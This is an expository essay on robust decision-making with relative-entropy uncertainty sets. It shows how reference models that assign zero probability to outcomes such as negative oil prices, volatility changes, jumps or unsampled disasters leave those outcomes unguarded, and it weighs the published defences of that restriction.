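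Birghila and colleagues use a closely related divergence on 2,167 large Danish fire-insurance claims from 1980 to 1990. In their fitted model, the probability of a claim above x falls roughly as x^(−2.03). When they set the order of the divergence to 2.86, the worst-case probability falls roughly as x^(−1.3). Over the range they plot, the worst-case claim sizes are only slightly above the ordinary 95% confidence interval, which they take as a sign that the fitted tail suits the data. This is reassuring about errors in the shape of the tail, provided the true tail is no heavier than the chosen order allows.

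If the fitted model has a finite maximum, the method cannot protect against outcomes above it. Blanchet and Murthy show that when γ is negative, every model in the ball has probability zero above the same endpoint, whether the ball is defined by relative entropy or a Rényi divergence. This could easily matter for the rainfall data, since the choice of α = 2 implies a confidence interval for γ that reaches down to about zero. Slightly different rainfall over the 48 years might have produced a negative estimate. With γ = −0.1 and the other fitted parameters unchanged, every model in the ball would assign probability zero to daily rainfall above 138 mm, whatever the radius.

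## What do the reference models in actual use rule out?

The 138 mm limit on daily rainfall came from the sign of one estimated parameter, and other reference models rule out outcomes in much the same way. An analyst picks a formula because it is convenient or fits most of the data, but the formula also determines which outcomes have probability zero, and the analyst may never think about them.

### Oil prices below zero

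A futures contract commits its buyer to take delivery of a commodity on a later date at a price agreed now. An option on that contract gives its holder the right to buy or sell it at a fixed price. Exchanges and traders value these options with formulas such as Black 76 and the Whaley model, which covers options that can be exercised early. Both formulas treat the future price as lognormal. In Black 76, the futures price after T years is

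F_T = F₀ exp(σ√T·Z − σ²T/2),

where F₀ is today's price, σ is the volatility (the typical size of proportional changes over a year) and Z is a standard normal variable. The exponential of any number is positive, so a price of zero or less has probability zero whatever volatility the analyst chooses.

This makes sense for shares, because shareholders can walk away from a bankrupt company and never lose more than they paid. It makes less sense for oil, which has to be stored. When the tanks are full, an owner may have to pay someone to take the oil away. Prices had already fallen below zero in other energy markets where supply exceeded what buyers or pipelines could take, including European electricity and west Texas natural gas in 2019.

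The price of the main US crude oil contract then fell below zero on 20 April 2020. *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a report by staff of the US futures regulator, the CFTC, describes the day. The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and storage was nearly full at Cushing, Oklahoma, where sellers under the contract deliver. The contract for May delivery had closed at $18.27 a barrel on Friday 17 April. It fell below zero at about 2:08 pm on Monday, dropped as low as −$40.32 and settled at −$37.63. This was the first time the price had been negative in the contract's 37 years. CFTC staff do not name a single cause. Contracts for later months all settled above zero that day, and the May contract settled at $10.01 on Tuesday, its last day of trading.

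The exchange had seen this coming. On 8 April CME Clearing (2020), the clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers on the exchange, published a plan to change its option model if prices kept falling. It would switch to the Bachelier model, in which the future price is

F_T = F₀ + s√T·Z,

with s measured in dollars. This distribution is normal, so it gives positive probability to prices below zero. CME already used it for options on the difference between two prices, which is often negative. The switch was to follow automatically once any month's crude oil contract settled below $8, and CME reserved the right to make it between $8 and $11. A week later, in CME Clearing's *Testing opportunities in CME's "New Release" environment for negative prices and strikes* (2020), it warned its members that some energy contracts might settle at negative prices.

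The plan relied on the price stopping somewhere in that range on its way down, but the price fell from $18.27 to −$37.63 between one settlement and the next. CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020), dated 21 April, changed the model afterwards, effective at the end of trading on the 22nd. On the day of the negative settlement, the model in official use still gave negative prices probability zero.

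CME was choosing a pricing formula, not making a robust decision. But suppose a trader had taken the lognormal model as P and guarded against every model in a relative-entropy ball around it. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so under any model in the ball, whatever the radius, someone who held one contract at Friday's closing price could lose at most $18,270. The actual loss by Monday's settlement was $55,900.

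The probabilities in an option model are not quite forecasts, because they include an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk. As Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) explain in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, a claim should have a price of zero exactly when it pays off only in events of probability zero. Otherwise somebody could get a chance of a profit for nothing. The adjustment therefore doesn't change which outcomes the lognormal model rules out.

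A normal reference model would have given a different result. With a standard deviation of $3 a day, starting from Friday's close, a price below zero on Monday would be 6.1 standard deviations away and have a probability of about 6 in 10 billion. A ball with η = 0.1 contains a model that raises this probability to 0.65%. Within the same ball, the probability of a settlement at or below −$37.63 can rise from about 10⁻⁷⁷ to 0.06%. These probabilities are small, but a trader with a large position would have had some reason to look at what happens below zero.

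Some analysts patch the lognormal model by adding a constant to the price before taking the logarithm, but this only lowers the minimum price. With a constant of $20, the model allows prices down to −$20, so the actual settlement would still have been impossible.

Under CME Clearing's *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020), every product that had moved to Bachelier returned to its previous model on 31 August. When prices are well above zero, the choice of model makes little difference to the value of ordinary options, which is presumably why people pay so little attention to the zero probability that the older models give negative prices. But anyone using a relative-entropy ball loses all protection against negative prices when the reference model changes back.

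### Drift and volatility

Economists and engineers often model a changing quantity, such as the logarithm of a price, as a diffusion. Over a short interval of length Δ, a diffusion changes by a normally distributed amount with mean μΔ and variance σ²Δ. The drift μ is its average rate of change, and σ is again the volatility. Letting Δ shrink towards zero gives a continuous path and usually simpler mathematics.

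Shrinking the interval also removes a large class of models from the ball. Hansen and colleagues point out that when relative entropy is finite, the imaginary second player can change a diffusion's drift but not its volatility.

Suppose the volatility is 20% a year under P and 21% under Q, with the same drift. Each observed change is then normal under both models, and the ratio of the variances is r = (0.21/0.20)² = 1.1025. The relative entropy per observation is

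½(r − 1 − ln r) = ½(0.1025 − 0.0976) ≈ 0.00246.

This formula does not depend on the length of the interval, so a one-minute observation contributes as much as a one-month observation. Relative entropy adds across independent observations, so the total for a year grows in proportion to the number of observations.

Now keep the volatility at 20% and raise the drift by 0.05 a year. Each change has a mean that is higher by 0.05Δ and a variance of 0.04Δ, so the relative entropy per observation is

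(0.05Δ)² / (2 × 0.04Δ) = 0.03125Δ.

This does shrink with the interval, and the total over a year is always 0.03125. Anderson and colleagues give the general formula for a continuous record as half the square of the ratio of drift change to volatility, per unit of time. Here the ratio is 0.25, so the formula gives ½ × 0.25² = 0.03125 per year.

| Observations in a year | Cost of 21% volatility instead of 20% | Cost of 0.05 more drift |
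|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly) | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 52 (weekly) | 0.128 | 0.031 |
| 252 (daily) | 0.620 | 0.031 |
| 98,280 (every trading minute) | 242 | 0.031 |
| Continuous record | infinite | 0.031 |

The two errors are about equally far from P with monthly data. With a continuous record, the ball excludes a volatility of 21%, or even 20.001%, at every radius.

As observations become more frequent, the sum of the squared changes over the year approaches the squared volatility, which is 0.04 under P and 0.0441 under Q. With a continuous record, the sum equals that value with probability one under each model, so each model rules out the other's value. With daily data, the sum is only an estimate of the squared volatility. Its standard deviation under P is about 0.0036, so a result of 0.0441 would not be unusual. With data for every minute, the standard deviation is about 0.0002, and the two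 models are easy to tell apart.

A year of daily data would typically favour a true volatility of 21% over 20% by odds of only about 1.9 to 1. By the designers' own standard, an analyst with such data should guard against the 21% model. If the analyst writes P in daily steps, the ball contains that model once the radius for the year reaches 0.62, but in continuous time no radius is large enough. The choice of time step therefore determines whether the ball can include errors in volatility at all.

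Anderson and colleagues concede that real data are discrete, which weakens the claim that volatility can be known exactly. They keep the continuous version partly because it is simpler and partly because volatility is much easier to estimate than drift, which makes errors in volatility relatively easy to detect.

Some decisions depend heavily on the volatility and little on the unknown drift. Suppose a share costs 100, interest rates are zero, and a dealer sells the right to buy the share for 100 in a year. At a volatility of 20%, the standard price of this option is 7.97. If the reference diffusion is correct, the dealer can cancel all the risk by continually adjusting a holding of the share. The dealer's final loss is then zero with probability one under P, and therefore under every model in the ball. The second player can change the drift as much as the radius allows without causing the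 dealer a loss.

If the true volatility is 21% and the price has no drift, the same dealer loses about 0.40 on average. At 40% volatility, the average loss is about 7.9, almost as much as the dealer received for the option. The worst-case expected loss over the ball is zero in both cases.

Hansen and colleagues removed one exclusion of this kind by discounting relative entropy. Without discounting, raising the drift by 0.05 adds 0.03125 a year to the relative entropy, which becomes infinite over an unlimited future. This is because P fixes the long-run average rate of change with probability one, and a different drift gives a different average. To keep such models in the set, Hansen and colleagues measure the relative entropy up to each time t, weight it by δe^(−δt), where δ is the decision maker's discount rate, and add up the results. A permanent drift change of 0.05 then has a discounted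 relative entropy of 0.03125/δ, or 0.625 at a discount rate of 5%.

They therefore require absolute continuity only over finite periods, so the decision maker can still fear a model that an infinite amount of data would refute. Discounting does not let the decision maker fear a model with a different volatility, because a continuous record over any period, however short, is enough to identify volatility.

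### Jumps

A diffusion has continuous paths, so it gives probability zero to any jump, such as a market crash that takes the price from 100 to 80 without passing through the values between. Anderson and colleagues also study reference processes that do jump, and their formulas show exactly what the second player can do with these processes.

The reference process specifies how often jumps of each size occur. The second player can multiply each of those rates by a factor h, which may depend on the size of the jump and on the current state. If P has jumps at a rate of λ a year and the second player multiplies that rate by a constant h, the relative entropy per year is

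λ(1 − h + h ln h).

Suppose P allows one crash a century, so λ = 0.01. Making crashes five times as frequent, or one every twenty years, adds about 0.040 a year to the relative entropy, only slightly more than changing the drift by 0.05 does. If P allows one crash in a million years, reaching the same rate adds about 0.49 a year. If P is a diffusion without jumps, λ is zero, so λh is zero for every h and the second player cannot introduce crashes.

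Writing the model in daily steps weakens this exclusion much less than it weakens the one for volatility. At a volatility of 20% a year, a one-day fall of 0.20 in the log price, or about 18% of the price, is nearly 16 standard deviations. The normal distribution gives it a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁷. A model in which such a day comes once in ten years on average therefore has finite relative entropy from P, but that relative entropy is at least 12 a year. A radius chosen to cover plausible errors in drift would be far too small to include this model.

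An analyst can avoid the problem by including rare jumps in the reference process, as Anderson and colleagues' framework permits. But the second player still cannot produce jumps of a size that P rules out. If P allows falls of up to 20%, the second player can make them more common but cannot produce a fall of 30% in one jump.

### Making volatility itself uncertain

Some economists have dropped the requirement that every model agree with a single reference about what is possible. In *Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time*, Epstein and Ji (2013) let a decision maker consider many possible volatilities, and their framework also allows the drift to be uncertain. The decision maker judges each choice by the least favourable model in the set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

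An event that is certain under one model in this set can be impossible under another. For example, the 20% and 21% models imply different values for the sum of squared changes. Epstein and Ji explain in their more technical companion paper, *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time* (2011), that no single probability measure can then define the impossible events for the whole set. No relative-entropy ball can therefore contain the set, whatever its reference model. Breuer and Csiszár also give sets of volatility scenarios as an example where it is hard to justify requiring every model to be absolutely continuous with respect to one reference model.

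If this approach lets the volatility vary between 15% and 25%, and the price has no drift, the least favourable model for a dealer who has sold the option keeps the volatility at 25% throughout. The option is then worth 9.95, but the dealer charged only 7.97, so the worst-case expected loss is about 2. With the ball around the 20% model, there was no expected loss.

The dealer now has to choose the limits, which also exclude some possibilities, such as a volatility of 30%. Epstein and Ji also work with continuous paths, so a sudden jump still has probability zero under every model. Their method at least makes the analyst state a range for the volatility, which a colleague can question more easily than a zero probability implicit in the mathematics of a diffusion.

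### Balls around past observations

Analysts can avoid choosing a formula by using the empirical distribution as the reference. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as the typical choice when the uncertainty set is a neighbourhood of a reference distribution. The empirical distribution gives each of n past observations a probability of 1/n and gives any outcome not among them a probability of zero.

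A relative-entropy ball around this distribution contains only reweightings of the sample. The second player can make last year's worst day more common but cannot add a worse one. The worst-case expected loss therefore cannot exceed the largest observed loss. With 1,000 observations, a radius of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 is always enough to reach that limit.

However large its radius, the ball also excludes every continuous distribution. If losses have a continuous distribution, the probability that the next one equals any of the 1,000 already observed is zero, so the true distribution puts all its probability on outcomes that the reference excludes. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, acknowledges that balls around samples can have "low or even zero" probability of containing the true distribution.

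Such a ball can still be useful when it excludes the true distribution, because the decision maker only needs the worst-case expected loss over the ball to be at least as large as the true expected loss. This is possible because a reweighted sample can have the right average even when its individual values are not quite right.

Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that this works for large samples. They use a radius that shrinks as the data accumulate, which for relative entropy is η = ρ/(2n), where ρ depends only on the desired confidence. For a fixed decision, the worst-case expected loss is then approximately

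sample mean + s√(ρ/n),

where s is the standard deviation of the losses in the sample. For 95% confidence that the true value is no higher than the bound, ρ is about 2.71 and its square root is 1.645. This gives the usual upper confidence limit from a statistics textbook, obtained by searching for the worst reweighting of the data.

Their theorem also covers the harder case where the analyst uses the same data to choose the decision. As n grows, the probability that the bound is at least the expected loss of the truly best decision approaches 95%. The main conditions are that the losses have finite variance and change smoothly with the decision, and that only one decision is best. The true distribution may be continuous, discrete or a mixture of the two.

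Lam's simulations show that the guarantee depends little on whether the set contains the true distribution. In them, a seller must order stock before knowing demand, which can take only 5 to 20 fixed values. Lam measures relative entropy with the two models in the opposite order, but still considers only reweightings of observed values. In each of 1,000 trials, Lam drew 30 observations and calculated the lowest and highest expected loss in two balls.

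The first ball was large enough to contain the true distribution about 95% of the time in large samples. Its bounds enclosed the true expected loss in 99.6% of trials with 5 possible values and in every trial with 10 or more, so they were wider than necessary. The second ball's radius was chosen to cover only the expected loss. With 20 possible values, that radius was 0.064, compared with about 0.50 for the first ball. The second ball was too small to contain the true distribution reliably, but its bounds enclosed the true expected loss about 95% of the time, as intended.

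A ball around a sample can correct for sampling error, as Duchi and colleagues intended. With 1,000 observations, the radius for 95% confidence is only about 0.00135. It shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, on the assumption that future outcomes will come from the same source as past ones. A decision maker who fears that the world has changed, or that the data came from unusually calm years, needs a different justification for the radius.

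### Disasters that the sample missed

The guarantee is also a statement about large samples, and a sample of 1,000 may not be large in the relevant sense. Suppose that a loss of 10 has probability 0.1, as before, and that a disaster has probability 1 in 10,000 and causes a loss of 100,000. The true expected loss is 1 + 10 = 11. The probability that 1,000 independent observations include no disaster is

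0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

So about nine times in ten, the reference model excludes the outcome that accounts for most of the expected loss. If a tenth of the observations are losses of 10 and the rest are zero, the sample mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3. The robust bound at 95% confidence is about 1.16, and even a very large radius would raise it only to 10.

If the sample includes one disaster, the bound jumps to about 300. The right answer is 11, but the analyst reports either a little over 1 or several hundred, depending almost entirely on luck. Although the stated confidence is 95%, the probability that the bound is high enough is about 10%.

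This is consistent with the theorem, since with enough data the disaster will appear many times and the bound will work. But the analyst would need about 30,000 observations, or more than 80 years of daily records, before the chance of seeing no disaster fell below 5%. For a disaster ten times rarer, they would need about 300,000. Whatever the sample size, some possible disaster is rare enough to be missing from the data and severe enough to dominate the expected loss. An analyst who has only the sample cannot tell whether they face such a disaster.

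An ordinary confidence interval would also miss the disaster, so this fault is not unique to relative entropy. But people do not usually describe a confidence interval as protection against the worst case.

Simulations by Duchi and colleagues show that the guarantee can need many observations to take effect, even when no single outcome dominates. In one set, they estimated conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. They used chi-square, another divergence that restricts the ball to reweightings of the sample. With 1,000 normally distributed observations, their 95% confidence interval contained the true value 94.6% of the time.

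The results were much worse with heavy-tailed data. In the harder of two cases, the interval contained the true value only 53% of the time with 1,000 observations, 67% with 10,000, and 94% with 100,000. In the same test, ordinary confidence intervals contained it 98% of the time with 1,000 observations. An analyst worried about extreme losses would probably have heavy-tailed data, and would have no simple way to check whether 1,000 observations were enough.

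Analysts can smooth the sample by replacing each observation with a narrow continuous curve centred on it, and use the result as the reference model. Lam notes that earlier researchers proposed smoothing because relative entropy requires absolute continuity, and that smoothing is statistically difficult. Smoothing lets continuous distributions into the ball but gives little protection against a disaster missing from the sample. If each curve is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the largest observed loss is 10, a loss of 100,000 has a positive probability of roughly e^(−5,000,000,000). A ball with η = 0.1 could raise that to about 2 in 100 billion, which would add about two millionths to the worst-case expected loss.

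## What is said in defence of leaving these outcomes out?

The economists and mathematicians who developed relative-entropy methods knew about this restriction. Hansen and colleagues state it in the introduction to their paper, and Breuer and Csiszár raise it as an objection to their own approach. Both groups keep the restriction and give reasons. Other researchers worry more about uncertainty sets that are too large, since someone who guards against everything gets no useful advice.

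### Models that limited data cannot rule out

Hansen and colleagues want the decision maker to guard only against models that would be hard to tell from P with a limited amount of data. If a rival model were true and easy to tell from P, the decision maker would soon see from the data that P was wrong and correct the mistake, so there is little need to prepare for such a model.

This is a sensible standard, but relative entropy applies it unevenly. Suppose that in each period P gives a loss of 0 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 10 with probability 0.1. One rival model raises the probability of losing 10 to 0.15. Another adds a 1% chance each period of losing 1,000, which P excludes, and otherwise follows P.

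Someone who initially considers P and a rival model equally likely does best to pick whichever fits the data better. The table shows how often that choice is wrong; guessing would be wrong half the time.

| Periods observed | Errors when the rival has a 15% chance of losing 10 | Relative entropy of that rival | Errors when the rival has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 | Relative entropy of that rival |
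|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.12 | 45% | infinite |
| 50 | 30% | 0.61 | 30% | infinite |
| 100 | 22% | 1.22 | 18% | infinite |

After 50 periods, the two rival models are equally hard to detect. Under the model that allows the loss of 1,000, the probability that it has not occurred is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. If it has not occurred, the data favour P and the choice is wrong. If P is true, the choice is always right, so the average error rate is half of 0.61, or about 30%.

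The ball can include the rival model that raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.5, but not the one that raises it to about 11. Small relative entropy guarantees that a model is hard to detect. By Pinsker's inequality, a total relative entropy of 0.61 means that every test errs at least 22% of the time. But a model with large relative entropy can also be hard to detect, so the detection argument doesn't justify leaving such models out.

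Defenders can reply that a single loss of 1,000 would prove P wrong, so the mistake could not last. This is a good reply if the decision maker can afford the loss, but a firm bankrupted by it would have no later decisions to improve. Suppose a decision maker who can afford the loss could cap it at 10 for 0.5 per period, but starts paying only after the first disaster. The first disaster comes after 100 periods on average, so waiting saves about 50 in payments. The disaster then costs 990 more than it would have with the cap. Waiting therefore costs about 940 overall, but only once.

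A decision maker who survives an outcome that the reference model P rules out still needs a new reference model. They must find it without using P, because conditioning P on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero.

A long record without a disaster is some reassurance, but it limits only the disaster's probability. After 50 uneventful periods, the usual 95% upper limit on that probability is about 5.8% per period. If the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from it could still be as high as 58 per period.

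The record also describes only the past. In *Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time*, Epstein and Ji consider the objection that frequent price data would soon remove any doubt about volatility. They reply that past volatility may be a poor guide to the future, because sophisticated people know that their own theories omit changing factors they understand poorly.

Epstein and Ji illustrate this with a series of urns, each containing 100 balls that can be red, green or yellow. One ball is drawn from each urn, and a quantity rises if it is red, falls if it is green and stays the same if it is yellow. In the simplest version there are no yellow balls, so a period without change is an excluded outcome. In another version each urn holds up to 20 yellow balls, and the number can differ from urn to urn, so nothing can be learned about the next urn from past draws. Epstein and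 Ji call this an extreme case, but milder versions are common. For example, a factory's safety record is a weaker guide to next year if the owner has just replaced the machinery.

They also object that, in earlier continuous-time models of ambiguity, the assumption that everyone agrees on which events are impossible was motivated by technical demands, "not by an economic rationale". This is a little unfair to Hansen and colleagues, who do give a rationale based on detection, but detection alone does not justify leaving out a rare disaster.

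### Doubt that outlasts the data

Learning creates a different difficulty for modelling lasting distrust of P. Hansen and colleagues cite a 1962 result by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who showed that if the true model Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P over an unlimited future, someone who starts with P and keeps conditioning on the data will eventually make nearly the same forecasts as someone who knows Q. Economists call this the merging of beliefs. If the ball contained only models of this kind, the decision maker would fear only errors that fade away.

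For example, suppose P again gives a loss of 10 with probability 0.1, independently in each period. A model with a permanent frequency of 20% does not qualify, because under P the long-run frequency is 10% with probability one. The permanent change in drift discussed earlier fails for the same reason. A model that raises the frequency to 20% for only 100 periods does qualify, with a total relative entropy of 4.44, but P's forecasts are correct again after those periods.

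To keep such permanent changes in the set, Hansen and colleagues discount relative entropy and require absolute continuity only over finite intervals, as in the drift example. If P gives probability zero to an event that can be determined from the record up to some date t, Q must do so too. But Q may still give positive probability to an event that P rules out if no finite record can determine whether it occurs, such as the long-run frequency being 20% rather than 10%.

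This is a useful repair, and it makes the set considerably larger. But it doesn't let in any excluded event that could happen at a definite date. Suppose that Q gives an excluded disaster a positive probability in year 100 and agrees with P until then. The discounted measure is

δ ∫ e^(−δt) KL(Q_t||P_t) dt,

where Q_t and P_t are the two models' probabilities for the record up to date t. From the end of year 100 onwards, KL(Q_t||P_t) is infinite. At a discount rate of 5%, those later years have a total weight of e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Multiplying infinity by 0.7% still gives infinity, so Q is outside the set.

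If the disaster has probability zero by the end of every year, then the probability that it ever happens is also zero, so leaving the date open makes no difference. The models that the weaker requirement adds can differ from P in their long-run averages, but not in whether a particular loss can occur next year or in a thousand years.

The repair was meant to preserve doubts that learning from P would otherwise remove. A possible disaster seems a good candidate for such a doubt, since conditioning P on more uneventful data never raises the disaster's probability above zero, however long the decision maker waits.

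### Adding nearby models

Breuer and Csiszár's more practical answer is to extend the set with distributions that have nearly the same expectations as those already in it.

The defence works well for losses that vary smoothly with the outcome. Suppose the loss changes by at most K when the outcome changes by one unit. Moving each outcome of a model Q in the ball by at most d then changes the expected loss by at most Kd. For example, an oil contract for 1,000 barrels gains or loses $1,000 when the price moves by a dollar. Rounding a continuous price to the nearest cent turns Q into a discrete model, which has infinite relative entropy from a continuous P. But rounding moves the price by at most half a cent, so the expected loss changes by at most $5.

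This disposes of the objection for ordinary rounding, and it suggests that infinite relative entropy is often a harmless technicality.

The bound fails if the loss jumps. Suppose a contract requires its holder to pay $1 million if the oil price falls to zero or below, which never happens under a lognormal reference model. Replacing a 1% chance of a price of one cent with a 1% chance of a price of zero changes that price by only a cent, but it raises the expected payment by $10,000.

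Nor does the bound help when the excluded outcome is far from anything P allows. Take a model Q from the ball and transfer a share ε of its probability to an excluded outcome with loss M. The expected loss changes by

ε(M − E_Q[L]).

In the example with three outcomes and a radius of 0.0444, the worst-case expected loss is 2. Moving 1% of the probability to a loss of 12 adds only 0.1, which an analyst could reasonably ignore. Moving 1% to a loss of 1,000 adds almost 10, and to a loss of a million about 10,000. Models like the last two could change a decision, but they are not close in expectation to anything in the ball, so Breuer and Csiszár's extension doesn't include them. Their reply therefore covers only the additions that make little difference.

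A further problem is that Breuer and Csiszár take the portfolio as given. They need expectations to be close only for that portfolio, but someone choosing among portfolios may be drawn to the ones for which expectations are not close.

For example, suppose another firm will pay a premium of 1 for insurance that pays out 1,000 in the excluded disaster. Under every model in the ball, each policy sold earns a certain profit of 1, so 100 policies earn 100. If the disaster actually has a 1% chance, each policy loses 9 on average, and 100 policies lose 900. Adding a model with a 1% chance of disaster might have made little difference to the firm's expected loss before the sale, but it makes a large difference afterwards, and the firm made the sale because it was the best choice under the robust calculation.

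### Guarding against too much

The best reason for restricting the set of models is that an unrestricted worst case is useless. If the decision maker considers every model of the three listed outcomes, the worst one makes the loss of 1,000 certain. They would then pay up to 990 for the cap that reduces the loss to 10, even if the loss has a true probability of 1%, so that the cap saves only 9.9 on average.

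The list of outcomes to include may also be endless. Somebody can always imagine a disaster that ruins the decision maker whatever they do. If that disaster is the worst case for every decision, the calculation gives no reason to prefer one decision to another. In their textbook chapter, Hansen and Sargent warn that concentrating only on bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

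Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, show how easily a set of models becomes too large. To ensure that a plan that looks best today will still look best later, they consider enlarging the set until any forecast it allows for one date can be combined with any forecast it allows for another. They call the enlarged set "rectangular".

In their simplest case, the decision maker learns at date 1 which group of outcomes has occurred, and learns the exact outcome at date 2. The total relative entropy of an alternative model is

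Σ πᵢ [εᵢ + ln(πᵢ/π̂ᵢ)],

where π̂ᵢ and πᵢ are the probabilities of group i under P and the alternative, and εᵢ is the relative entropy between the two models within that group. Because πᵢ multiplies εᵢ, an alternative can distort the probabilities within a group enormously if it also makes that group very unlikely. The enlarged set must then allow the same distortion after the group has occurred, when it is no longer unlikely.

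Suppose the limit on total relative entropy is 0.05. For a group with a 10% probability under P, the enlarged set allows a relative entropy of up to about 0.67 within the group. For any group with a probability below about 4.9%, the relative entropy within the group has no limit. In continuous time, the enlarged set includes every alternative that Hansen and Sargent's framework can represent, however far from P. They reject this set because it produces implausibly cautious decisions.

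But every model in that oversized set is absolutely continuous with respect to P over finite intervals, so excluding the outcomes P rules out did not keep the set to a sensible size. The limit on relative entropy had done so before the enlargement removed that limit.

An analysis can be disciplined without giving the disaster zero probability. Suppose the analyst lets the disaster have a probability of up to 1% and keeps the other 99% within the original ball of radius 0.0444. The worst-case expected loss is then 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.98, which justifies paying 0.5 for the cap but not 500. The analyst has to defend the choice of 1%, which may be difficult, but would also have to defend a choice of zero.

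Hansen and Sargent themselves recommend a check that does not depend on leaving outcomes out. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952 that a worst-case decision is reasonable only if the least favourable distribution behind it is reasonable. An analyst can calculate that distribution and ask whether anyone should take it seriously. A distribution that makes the disaster certain would fail, but one that gives it a 1% chance might pass, depending on what the decision maker knows about the disaster.

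Chen, Lin and Xu make a related objection in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Confidence Bands for Probability Density Functions*. They point out that the worst-case distribution in many uncertainty sets is discrete. If the uncertain quantity is continuous, as they take an electricity price to be, the decision maker is preparing for a distribution that cannot be true. They propose a set containing only distributions with a density, and use data to set upper and lower limits on that density at each point. In their tests on inventory ordering and portfolio choice, this gave better decisions on new data, especially when observations were few.

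Excluding discrete distributions probably does not account for much of the improvement. A distribution concentrated on three prices is discrete, but spreading the probability at each price over a tenth of a cent gives the distribution a density and barely changes the expected loss. The upper limit on the density excludes such spikes. One version of Chen and colleagues' method also requires the analyst to know an interval that contains every possible value, and they suggest estimating it conservatively. The analyst can make the interval wide enough to include extreme prices, so a set can exclude implausible spikes without excluding large losses.

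### Must all the models agree on what is impossible?

Some economists have asked whether reasonable principles of choice imply agreement about which events are impossible. Models that give probability zero to exactly the same events are called mutually absolutely continuous. Epstein and Marinacci (2007), in *Mutual Absolute Continuity of Multiple Priors*, study this property for a decision maker who holds several probability distributions, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

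When models disagree about whether a disaster is possible, a decision maker may treat it as possible in one choice and impossible in another. Suppose the decision maker considers two models, P and the rival with a 1% chance of disaster, and judges each option by the worse of the two. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the rival is worse, and reducing the loss to 900 lowers the worst-case expected loss from 10.99 to 9.99. If insurance instead turns the disaster into a net gain of 100, P is the worse model, and raising the gain to 200 does not change the worst-case expected loss.

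This can't happen with a finite set of models that agree about what is impossible. An improvement in any possible outcome then lowers the expected loss under every model, so it always counts. That consistency is attractive, but the person in the example does not seem foolish to prepare for a disaster that may be possible while declining to rely on a windfall that may be impossible.

A relative-entropy ball does not guarantee that its models and P rule out the same outcomes. Every model in it must rule out what P rules out, but some may rule out more. In the example, a model that makes the loss of 10 impossible has a relative entropy of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, so a ball with a radius of 0.2 contains it.

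A different principle gives some support to having one reference model. Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1970 that a strict preference should survive a change in outcomes on a sufficiently small event. For example, no price exceeds every N, so changing what happens only when the price exceeds a high enough N should not reverse a strict preference.

Chateauneuf, Maccheroni and colleagues (2005), in *Monotone continuous multiple priors*, show that in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory this principle requires probabilities to add up properly over infinite sequences of events. It also requires the set of models to be weakly compact, a technical condition that keeps the set from being too spread out. A standard theorem in measure theory then implies that there is a single probability model that allows every event allowed by any model in the set.

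However, the common reference model need not be the analyst's P. With finitely many outcomes, Arrow's principle holds for any set of models, even if some of them allow the disaster, and a model that gives every outcome positive probability can serve as the common reference. The principle supports having some common list of impossible events, but it gives no reason to think that the zeros in a particular reference model are correct.

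### Hansen and Sargent's later work

Hansen and Sargent have since moved beyond a single reference model. In their 2022 paper, the decision maker starts with a family of "structured" models, which have a few meaningful parameters that may change over time. The decision maker worries that all of these models are wrong, and so also considers the "unstructured" models near each one. This lets the decision maker take several accounts of economic growth seriously, for example, while distrusting them all.

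Hansen and Sargent build every model in the family by multiplying the probabilities of one baseline model by a likelihood ratio. Zero times any ratio is zero, so every model in or around the family also excludes any event that the baseline excludes at a finite date. They mention but do not adopt an approach by the mathematician Shige Peng that allows uncertainty about volatility without absolute continuity. They observe that standard likelihood-ratio analysis does not apply to it.

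Hansen and Sargent's textbook chapter keeps the restriction in a more general setting. They represent a misspecified model by the ratio of its density to that of the original model, and they assume that the original density is positive for every outcome under consideration. The search for a worst case therefore never includes an outcome that the original model excludes. They handle doubts about the weights on candidate models in the same way, by multiplying the original weights by a ratio. If the analyst lists a disaster model but gives it a weight of zero, its weight stays zero whatever the ratio.

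The baseline in the 2022 paper has a more modest role than P has in an ordinary ball. It is mainly a device for writing down the other models, and the decision maker need not consider it the most believable one. With a finite list of outcomes, an analyst could use the same construction with a baseline that allows the disaster, and include one structured model that gives the disaster a 1% chance. The unstructured models around that one could then make the disaster even more likely. Hansen and Sargent's published version works with continuous paths, so it excludes sudden jumps. Even with a finite list, the analyst would have to think of the disaster before adding it.

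## Which other uncertainty sets can reach excluded outcomes, and at what price?

A relative-entropy ball ignores the disaster if the reference model P gives it zero probability, even when the analyst has listed it with a loss of 1,000. One remedy is to keep the ball and change P. Another is to measure the difference between models in a way that lets the imaginary second player put probability on a listed outcome that P excludes. How much probability the player can put there varies greatly from measure to measure.

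### The growth rule

Relative entropy belongs to a family of measures called φ-divergences. With finitely many outcomes, each has the form

D(Q||P) = Σ pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. For relative entropy, φ(t) = t ln t − t + 1.

Each outcome contributes pφ(q/p) to the sum, which equals q × φ(t)/t, where t = q/p. As p shrinks to zero with q fixed, t grows without limit. If φ(t)/t also grows without limit, the contribution becomes infinite, and no ball contains Q. If φ(t)/t approaches a finite number c, the contribution becomes cq, so a ball can contain Q as long as q is small enough. This c is the constant in the extra dual condition that Kuhn and colleagues derive, through which a loss on an excluded outcome can affect the answer.

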